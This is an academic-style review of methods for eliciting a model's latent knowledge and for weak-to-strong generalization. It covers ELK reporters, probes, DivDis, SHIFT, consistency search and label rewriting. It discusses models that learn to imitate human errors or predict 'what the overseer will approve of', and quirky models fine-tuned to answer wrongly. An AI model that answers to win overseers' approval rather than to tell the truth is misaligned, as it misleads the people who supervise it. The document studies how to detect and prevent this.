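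However, the network can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. For example, a thief might first disable the camera and then take the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, the network can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that relied on the earliest available answer would then give the answer a human would give.

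The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal from its prize competition to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the idea that reality varies in ways a human observer would not see. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one. They set this very high standard because they want methods that keep working as models become much more capable. That they found no such method does not show that a real network would learn the human simulator, and they describe several of the strategies as worth exploring further.

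They are more hopeful about dealing with human errors than about choosing between two reporters that fit equally well. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that an alternative is better, and training AI critics to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. People can then leave doubtful examples unlabeled, which is what fixed the head in the example with 1,000 labels. They also suggest measuring how the training data influences the reporter, to find the few examples that push it toward the human simulator, and then rechecking or removing them.

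They think people could be confident enough on some questions to be wrong only one time in a billion, especially with a critic's help. The FrontierMath figures do not refute this, because those problems were written to be extremely hard, while people building a trusted set could choose questions they are sure about. But confidence is a less useful guide on conflict examples, because a good shortcut makes people feel certain of the wrong answer, and removing the examples that puzzle them would leave those errors in the set.

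A comment under *Article Review*, a LessWrong post on latent-knowledge research, disputes that imperfect grading has to produce a model that exploits the grader's mistakes. The commenter argues that rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, and that which ones they strengthen depends on more than the final score. This doubt is reasonable for training a whole network, but less so for fitting a linear head. That is a convex problem, so ordinary training approaches the lowest loss whatever path it takes. If the human answer fits the labels better, the head will normally use it.

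### Why current experiments may be too easy

When the trusted set contains no conflict examples, the result depends on whether the truth or the human answer takes up more of the representation. Burns and colleagues identify two ways their experiments with small labelers may differ from humans supervising a superhuman model. Both differences would favor the human answer.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current models do. The strong students in the experiments had no comparable reason to represent a smaller model's mistakes, and larger students even seemed to find the labeler's errors harder to imitate. If "what a person would say" is a prominent feature of a future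 model, a head trained on human labels could copy people's errors much more easily than the experiments suggest.

The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that the students probably trained on text containing questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. A superhuman model may acquire its best abilities in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its actions. No text would then contain the answers, and they could be harder to bring out. The experiment with AlexNet's labels on DINO's features partly addresses this, but people can name most of the objects in those photographs, so it does not show that superhuman knowledge would be equally easy to decode.

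As Burns and colleagues point out, the bias in weak labels is unknown, and this matters for all four sources of trusted labels. A developer who does not know the shortcut can only gather as many kinds of reliable labels as possible and hope that some contradict it.

Without correct labels, it is also hard to tell whether a retrained head has worked. Burns and colleagues compared their students' answers with correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. Nobody could make these comparisons on a task that humans cannot evaluate. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

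## Does a last layer trained on easy examples work on hard ones?

The shortcuts people rely on also fail on some inputs that people can check. For example, a polished one-page proof may have a gap that a careful mathematician can find in an hour. A developer could build a balanced trusted set from easy conflict examples like this one, train a new last layer on it, and then apply that layer to proofs that no person can follow. This is probably the most practical kind of trusted set, but it works only if the direction that encodes the core feature on easy inputs also encodes it on hard ones.

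### What has to carry over

Suppose that on easy inputs the core feature moves the representation along a direction e, and that a head fitted to the easy trusted set uses exactly this direction as its weights. On hard inputs, the core feature may move the representation along another direction, h, and a shortcut may move it along a third, k. All three directions have length 1. The head's score on a hard input is then

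score = a·y·(e · h) + b·s·(e · k) + noise

where y is the correct label and s is the shortcut's answer, each +1 or −1, and a and b measure how strongly the representation encodes them. The product e · h is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With a = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and no shortcut, accuracy on hard inputs depends on e · h as follows.

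| e · h | Accuracy on hard inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 2% |

The head does equally well on easy inputs in all four cases, so a developer who can check only easy answers cannot tell which case applies.

The shortcut term can cause errors on hard examples even when the easy set is balanced. Balancing removes the weight on shortcuts that vary within the set, but a shortcut that appears only on hard inputs can still get some weight by accident, because k may not be perpendicular to e. If e · h is 0.5, b is 4 and e · k is only 0.2, the head gets 96% of ordinary hard examples right but 58% of conflict examples.

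The direction a probe learns can reverse in real language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements, then tested them on negated versions of the same kind of fact. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation and 0 for perfectly reversed separation. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on plain facts, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. In the middle layers, they separated true from false statements for both plain and negated facts.

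One possible explanation is that the early layers encode whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, as Paris and France do. Such an association matches the truth of a plain statement but is the opposite of the truth when the statement is negated. People find both kinds of statement easy, so a trusted set can differ from its target in important ways even when the two are equally difficult.

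*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. Only the more capable models showed consistent truth directions, which would favor a strong student. According to the paper, this evidence is preliminary and the probes may measure something other than truth.

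### Models trained to answer wrongly

In the most direct test, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 two-answer datasets, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For sentence pairs, Bob's rule was the familiar shortcut of looking for words like "never" and "nobody". For addition, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

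The researchers then fitted linear probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. "Easy" and "hard" meant the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. The definition of difficulty varied:

- For arithmetic, it was the size of the numbers.
- For facts about cities and books, it was how small the city was or how few readers had rated the book.
- For science questions, product reviews and sentence pairs, it was the average loss of a family of other language models.

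Mallen and colleagues warn against treating these as measures of how hard the examples are for people. Anyone with a calculator or an atlas could check the answers to many of the hard examples.

The training questions include conflict examples for Bob's rule, since Alice's labels are correct even where the rule fails. But in Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn a second shortcut, predicting the model's output instead of the truth. That probe would repeat Bob's errors on his questions.

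The best method ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer attached (a contrast pair), and fitted logistic regression to the two representations together. Its AUROC on Bob's hard questions was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes fitted to Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for probes fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts. Training on easy questions therefore recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. The same method recovered 89% when it was trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's without separating them by difficulty, so going from easy to hard questions lowered recovery by about 14 percentage points.

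The cost varied widely between tasks. The table shows the share of the gap that the contrast-pair method recovered.

| Task | All difficulties | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 92% | 92% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Squaring | 80% | 75% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |

Subtraction lost almost half of the gap while addition lost little, even though the two tasks look alike and used the same kind of wrong rule. So if easy examples are enough for one task, a developer can't safely assume they will be enough for the next.

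These results come from earlier layers rather than the last one. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose probe had an AUROC on easy questions that exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reached 0.90, for example, the threshold would be 0.88. Probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes reproduced the model's wrong output.

The last layer still contained information about which answers were correct, however. A probe trained on that layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice's. Retraining the last layer would therefore have worked with trusted labels for Bob's prompts, but Alice's prompts alone did not reliably determine which of the layer's features to use. A developer with only easy labels may do better to fit the head partway through the network, which takes no more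 compute.

But the earliest accurate layer might well be one where the direction reverses under negation, since probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* were almost perfect on plain facts from the fourth layer on. Some trusted examples need to differ from the rest in form so that the developer can reject such a layer.

The method used to fit the last layer also matters. A simpler method than logistic regression sets the weights to the average representation of true examples minus that of false ones. It recovered 76% of the gap across all difficulties and 69% when trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones. Ordinary logistic regression without contrast pairs dropped more, from 81% to 68%, possibly because it exploits details that help only on easy questions.

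Mallen and colleagues also used Alice's easy questions to build a detector for unusual internal activity. It measures how far the pattern of probe outputs across all layers is from the patterns on those easy questions. Using the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide when to distrust the model's output, even if it does not supply the right answer.

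The setup favors probes because fine-tuning on Alice's prompts gave the models correct labels, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. A student trained only on a weak labeler's answers gets no such training. Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might always rely on something other than the truth that agrees with it wherever people can check. Its answers to easy questions would then look like Alice's, and nothing in the prompt would show where they stopped matching the truth.

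### From grade school to college

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested ordinary pretrained models on school science, high-school and college science exams, trivia and math word problems. They measured hardness in seven ways. Six reflect difficulty for humans, such as grade level, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh is how poorly smaller models predict the answer. The measures were only weakly correlated, so a question that is hard by one may be easy by another.

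They compared training on easy and hard questions with a ratio like the performance gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If a model scores 40% without training, 52% after easy training and 55% after hard training, easy training recovers 12 of the 15 points gained from hard training, or 80%.

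With eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures. Hase and colleagues report the same finding for linear heads trained on frozen representations with 160 questions. Worked examples that only showed the task's format did not explain the gains. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy questions may bring out a representation of truthfulness that does not depend on difficulty, which a retrained head would need.

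The benefit shrank as the training examples got easier. For college science questions, training on high-school examples worked about as well as training on college examples. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. The school questions came from a different dataset, so some of this decline may come from their topics or wording rather than their difficulty.

A ratio of 100% also means only that training on easy examples worked as well as training on hard ones. If a last layer trained on hard examples relies on a shortcut, one trained on easy examples can score as well by using the same shortcut. The study did not separate ordinary examples from conflict examples, and people had reliably labeled all the test questions. Hase and colleagues add that the models may have seen some of those questions during pretraining and memorized the answers.

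The results on chess were less favorable. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on puzzles of all levels. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, a score based on how often human players solve it. The maximum rating of the training puzzles ranged from 800 to 1,300, depending on the run, and the hard test puzzles were rated 2,000 or more.

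Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, and often improved accuracy on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. They started from a high level because they had seen many chess games in pretraining, and fine-tuning on up to 50,000 easy puzzles may have shifted them toward easy positions. Freezing the earlier layers would protect the features from such a shift, but the last layer could still learn to favor features that work best on easy puzzles.

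In language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently answered it correctly. They kept the number of training examples constant. Even with only correct labels, accuracy usually rose as they allowed harder training questions, although large models often did well with easy ones.

Before relying on a head, a developer can run a version of this test on problems that people can check. The developer would fit the head to the easiest third and measure its accuracy on conflict examples from the hardest third. Low accuracy would be a clear warning, but even high accuracy wouldn't show whether the head works on problems too hard for people to check, where the chess results suggest that the benefit may disappear.

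### How to divide a labeling budget

Easy examples are also cheaper to label, and their labels are more often correct. In tests with linear heads on Llama-2-70b, Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. On the same budget, easy examples more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On the science exams, easy examples were the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

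Such error rates are realistic. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, the exam collection used in their experiments, and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level questions. Their experiments did not tie the label errors to a shortcut. If the wrong labels for hard questions fell mainly on conflict examples, labels for easy questions would probably become preferable at lower error rates.

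A developer may instead be able to choose between good and weak labels for the same inputs. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set notional prices of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a weak one. They used LoRA and a new head to fine-tune Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on good ones. The table shows the best split they found between weak and good labels for each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

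| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Many weak labels are more useful than a few good ones when the budget is very small, and weak labels are unnecessary when it is very large. A mixture works best in between. For example, if 90% of the labels are weak, $257 buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with roughly half the money going to each kind.

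This order of training resembles Burns and colleagues' two-stage proposal. But Mallen and Belrose also changed the earlier layers in the second stage, and they did not balance the good labels against a shortcut. If 5% of the data were conflict examples, 135 good labels chosen at random would include about seven. A developer worried about a shortcut would have to spend much of the budget on finding conflict examples, and might want good labels even at the smallest budgets.

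They also tried using the good labels on inputs where the student, after training on weak labels, gave probabilities closest to 50%. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. This method may help less against a shortcut, because a student that has learned the shortcut can be confidently wrong on conflict examples.

Stronger students may need fewer good labels. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 good labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. Mallen and Belrose did not study how to reach accuracy above 99%, and they note that good labels could matter either more or less there.

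### When another feature stands out more than the truth

Canavan and colleagues planted a competing feature, which the tests on school questions and chess had not done, and tested several methods, including an easy-to-hard one. For that method, they fitted a linear probe to statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder material, including the math problems on which a planted statement of agreement lowered most methods' accuracy.

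The probe failed more clearly on political comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which have unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Although the prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B was about factual correctness, the probe's answers agreed more with political leaning. The same happened with almost every other method. On a set of online comments, where the prompt was about sexually explicit content, the answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicit content, or better.

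The formula for hard inputs suggests how this can happen. Number comparisons contain no politics, so fitting them does nothing to make the head's direction perpendicular to the political one. If the representation encodes political leaning much more strongly than correctness, even a small overlap between the two directions can determine the answer. Missing knowledge may also explain some of the failure, since an eight-billion-parameter model may not represent whether an obscure political claim is true.

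These results are stronger evidence against easy examples in general than against easy conflict examples. The number comparisons lacked the true and false statements from both political sides that a balanced trusted set would have contained. Using more varied easy examples may not make up for this. In preliminary tests on the math problems, adding other simple factual datasets to the number comparisons made little difference.

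Burns and colleagues tested an even more prominent competing feature by adding the weak labeler's answer to every prompt, as an opinion about whether the proposed answer was correct. Students fine-tuned on the weak labels could then fit those labels by copying the opinion. These students recovered almost none of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training on easy questions with correct labels and randomly chosen opinions would penalize this copying, but the experiment did not include such questions.

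Trusted examples still help when the target is not prominent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the target was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and a method that used no labels did no better than guessing. A few labeled poems could at least show what the labels were meant to capture.

Canavan and colleagues had one notable success with the number probe, using it to separate harmless sequences of computer commands from sequences that download and run a dummy malicious program. With Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.87. Methods that had to learn from the command data scored at most 0.75 when 99% or 100% of their training sequences were safe, whereas the number probe's score did not depend on the proportion of safe sequences. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the number probe's AUROC was only 0.67. Training on easy examples carried over better in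 the more capable model, as it did in the quirky-model experiments.

Canavan and colleagues also checked whether methods gave less confident scores on questions where they should not be trusted. They mixed math problems with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer, so a good method would give the judgments scores near the middle. They then measured what share of the total variation in scores came from differences among the math problems. This share is 50% when a method spreads its scores equally on both kinds of question, and it approaches 100% when the judgments all get middling scores. It was below 60% for every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method, including some that ranked the math solutions well, so a developer could not have used these scores to set aside the questions with no correct answer.

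## What could take the place of trusted labels?

A balanced trusted set lets the new head distinguish the intended feature from others that also fit the labels. When nobody can supply enough correctly labeled conflict examples, other kinds of information might serve the same purpose. Researchers have tried a few well-chosen questions, human judgments about features, logical consistency, and the strong model's own answers.

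### Several heads and a few queries

Suppose a training set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. A head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both fit every label, but ordinary training produces only one head. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes training both and then choosing between them. Choosing might take a single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert.

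Their method, DivDis, gives a network several heads that share all the earlier layers. It needs labeled data, in which the shortcut may match every label, and unlabeled data in which the shortcut and the core feature often disagree. Training minimizes

loss = Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

where fᵢ is a head, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The first term is the usual loss on the labeled data, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The third keeps each head's predictions close to an expected mix of classes, p(y). Without it, a head could make its predictions uninformative by giving every unlabeled example the same label.

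Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head whose predictions are always the opposite of another's uses the same feature. On a pool of Waterbirds images with balanced backgrounds, two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69, and so do a background head and its exact opposite. A background head and a bird head agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. But if bird and background agree in 95% of the pool, the mutual information of those two heads is still 0.49, and training may favor heads that use something else. The pool therefore needs plenty of images where bird and background conflict, but they don't need labels.

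To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabeled examples by how much the heads disagree, asks for labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues normally use two heads and 16 labels. On images that combine a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough. They also prove how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best head with probability 1 − δ:

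m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

N is the number of heads, and Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best two. If two heads' error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough to pick the better one with 95% certainty. With the same Δ, 54 labels are enough for twenty heads, but a Δ of 10 points requires 877 labels even for two heads. The number of features in the representation does not matter, because the labels are used only to choose among finished heads, not to fit thousands of weights.

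To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed all conflict examples from the datasets. For unlabeled data, they used held-out images or sentences that were balanced or less biased. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Task (shortcut) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
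| MultiNLI (negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

ERM and group DRO did not use the unlabeled data, which explains some of the difference. In a comparison closer to this report's subject, DivDis with four labels did better than deep feature reweighting with 128. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so the queries help only if training has made the heads different.

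DivDis also scored above 75% on the digit-and-vehicle images at full correlation, where Kirichenko and colleagues' probe stayed near 61%. The two studies measured accuracy differently, but DivDis plausibly does better because it trains the shared layers as well as the heads. The unlabeled images can therefore push the network to represent cars and trucks, which training a new head alone could not do.

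It may also be that no head uses the core feature, and then more queries cannot help. In a test with collages of four pictures, each of which predicted the label, the best of four heads reached 53.4% accuracy on the hardest picture, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for a network trained to use that picture. On real chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a chest drain, the AUROC for patients without drains rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. Even that gain required knowing about the drains, because the researchers balanced the unlabeled images by whether a drain was present.

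Tasks beyond human ability are difficult for DivDis because its heads disagree on exactly the conflict examples. If a weak labeler answers the queries and gets most of them wrong, DivDis selects the shortcut. But sixteen correct answers are much easier to get than five hundred. A developer could afford to build and test sixteen batteries, or to have a few long proofs written out in Lean.

The labels also have to be correct, or the first term of the loss penalizes the head that uses the core feature. A developer could label only easy inputs, which people can judge, and use hard inputs as the unlabeled data. In the SmartVault story, this might produce both the direct translator and the human simulator, but someone would still have to find out which head was the direct translator.

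### Judging features instead of examples

A person may be able to recognize a shortcut inside a network without knowing the right answer to any question where the shortcut fails. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a procedure called SHIFT, which removes features that a person considers irrelevant to the task.

Single neurons rarely have a clear meaning, so SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary:

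x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as x has entries. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased labels.
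2. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects.
3. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each of these features and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the model.
5. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the same biased labels.

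The test used short professional biographies and the small language model Pythia-70M. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label. In step 2, the researchers found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They measured the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

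| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data and came within three points of it on the worst group. SHIFT's labeled data included no male nurses or female professors. Retraining on biased labels did little harm, probably because the model had little information about gender left to use.

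The human judgments also compared well with an automatic choice of features. When Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, average accuracy was the same as with SHIFT before retraining, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. But the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut because they had chosen it as the shortcut. SHIFT does not require that knowledge, but the experiment does not show how well someone without it would have sorted the features.

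Later studies have mostly improved the search for features or reduced the computation it takes. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts and improved profession accuracy by 1.7%. However, it used the balanced set to choose which features to remove, so it did not test human judgment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the features by fitting a sparse linear classifier to them. On three language models, this method was about as accurate as SHIFT, with fewer features and less computing time. Both studies used the same collection of biographies, so they add little evidence about other shortcuts.

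The autoencoder can also miss a shortcut, and a person cannot inspect a feature that the dictionary lacks. In Marks and colleagues' models, the unexplained part ε(x) accounted for 1–15% of the activations' variance. The specialized features in *Decoding Dark Matter* explained some of what a general autoencoder had left unexplained, which suggests that rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from the dictionary. Training autoencoders for large models also takes a lot of compute.

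Removing a feature can also have uneven effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed the features that contributed most to a language model's demographic associations with various jobs. Bias fell for some jobs and rose for others, and removing gender features changed almost nothing for most jobs. Deleting the features that seem to carry a bias may therefore not remove it, though the features in this study were not necessarily from a sparse autoencoder.

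On superhuman tasks, the core feature may be one that no person understands, so a reviewer who removes everything that looks irrelevant could delete it. A safer rule would be to remove only the features the reviewer recognizes as shortcuts, though this could leave some shortcuts in. SHIFT would be most useful when people can recognize the shortcut even though they don't know the right answer. One such shortcut could be "what the overseer will approve of". Marks and colleagues mention that this signal may predict training rewards as well as good behavior does.

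### Searching for consistent answers

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses this fact to look for the truth without any labels. Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, introduced it with three other researchers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method makes a contrast pair from each question by attaching "Yes" and then "No". It subtracts the average activation of each version, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. It then fits a linear probe p that minimizes

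loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions and p is the probability that the answer is correct. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out giving both a probability of one half.

People supply only the questions, the two possible answers, and a choice of which direction means "true". They have to make that choice because the loss is the same if the probe marks every false answer as true. In their tests, Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that scored better against correct labels. They cite earlier results in which CCS outperformed asking the model directly on ten language datasets.

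Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that many features other than truth minimize the loss. Suppose a probe tracks a yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether a character in the prompt would answer "Yes". If it gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and gives the "No" version the opposite, both terms of the loss are zero. Because the loss is the same for any such property as for the truth, the representation determines which one the probe finds. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have similar trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

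Human opinions pass the consistency test as easily as an imaginary character's opinions do. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a polished proof will also deny that it is invalid, so a probe that reproduces the reviewer's mistakes can have zero loss.

A later method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on these labels works as well as fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced the method, also examined a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators answered 60% of the test questions correctly, and only 53.8% of their training labels were right. Prompting a model with those labels failed to bring out its full ability. Coherence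 is attractive in such cases because it does not depend on people's answers, but labels that follow a prominent shortcut can also predict one another.

Canavan and colleagues tried to get around the problem by combining 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. One version weighted the probes by their agreement with the group, and another by their accuracy on easy labeled questions. On the PolitiFact comments, the only methods that did not favor political leaning over factual correctness were ensembles built from the main directions in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differed. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe with the CCS loss on hard questions and the ordinary loss on easy ones at the same time. None of these combinations worked reliably across all the tests.

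The mix of unlabeled questions can also matter. CCS did at least as well as with a balanced set when all the math solutions used for training were wrong, but much worse when all of them were right. A developer who can't check the solutions wouldn't know which case applied.

### Letting the strong model rewrite the weak labels

A weak label can show what the labeler wants and still contain the labeler's mistakes. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) try to remove the mistakes while preserving what the labeler wants by having the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them.

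In the main example, weak models teach a stronger one to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B wrongly answered John Wayne, in pirate style. GPT-3.5, given a few other weak answers in its prompt, used the same style but correctly named Paul Newman. The method generates new answers this way for the whole training set and then fine-tunes the strong model on them, with no human input beyond the original weak labels.

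The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, averaged over four weak labelers. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Weak labels, passed through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Rewriting was the only method that both preserved the content and transferred the style. On math problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it substantially worse, while fine-tuning it on rewritten solutions improved it. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were limited. Somerstep and colleagues argue that researchers should claim weak-to-strong generalization only when fine-tuning improves the strong model, because the model may already have been better than its labeler. The performance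 gap recovered does not include a comparison with the strong model before fine-tuning.

Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. When the model reads weak examples, it updates the weight on each concept k by Bayes' rule:

P(k | examples) ∝ αₖ Πⱼ P(y′ⱼ | xⱼ, k)

where αₖ is the weight before the examples and y′ⱼ is the weak answer to question xⱼ. They prove that the influence of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. If a biased labeler's overlap with the intended concept falls by half, their bound requires four times as many examples.

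But the proof assumes that the labeler's errors do not resemble any other concept, and a shortcut breaks that assumption. Suppose we represent each concept as a vector of length 1, and the labeler's vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with the shortcut. Its squared distance is then 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 from the truth and 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 from the shortcut. The shortcut fits the weak labels better, so adding examples tends to increase the model's confidence in the wrong concept.

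Somerstep and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to teach a model to write about women more often in stories about 52 male-dominated jobs. The weak labels were biographies of famous women with factual errors added. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these examples, it treated the false accounts of the women's achievements as part of what the labeler wanted. They instead asked it to improve each biography separately, without inferring anything. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9.03 out of 10 for accuracy after fine-tuning on the improved biographies, compared with 7.80 after fine-tuning on the uncorrected ones. Training on the improved biographies also raised the share of its stories about women from 71% to 96%.

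Rewriting may also leave errors that extra data cannot remove. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in a broader version of the same framework, rewritten labels generally keep some influence from the wrong concepts. They propose sorting the strong model's own outputs into clusters, finding the cluster closest to the weak labels, and training only on that cluster. In a small persona test, this method transferred the persona without reducing accuracy, but they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. The method would also choose the wrong cluster if the weak labels were closer to the shortcut than to the truth.

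Rewriting labels for superhuman tasks assumes that the strong model already tends to answer correctly when nobody corrects it. A model that has learned to give answers people accept would replace one human mistake with another. The experiments fine-tuned whole models, but a developer could also train just the last layer on rewritten labels, with the same risk.

### Who still has to recognize the shortcut?

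SHIFT relies on a person recognizing the shortcut when they see the feature, but they don't have to suspect it beforehand. With DivDis, nobody has to name the shortcut, but someone has to correctly answer a few of the questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Consistency search and label rewriting can run without either kind of judgment, but both are likely to return the shortcut if it is more prominent than the truth or explains the weak labels better. The developer would then discover the failure only by recognizing the shortcut in the results, as Somerstep and colleagues did with the biographies, or by getting correct answers to some conflict examples.
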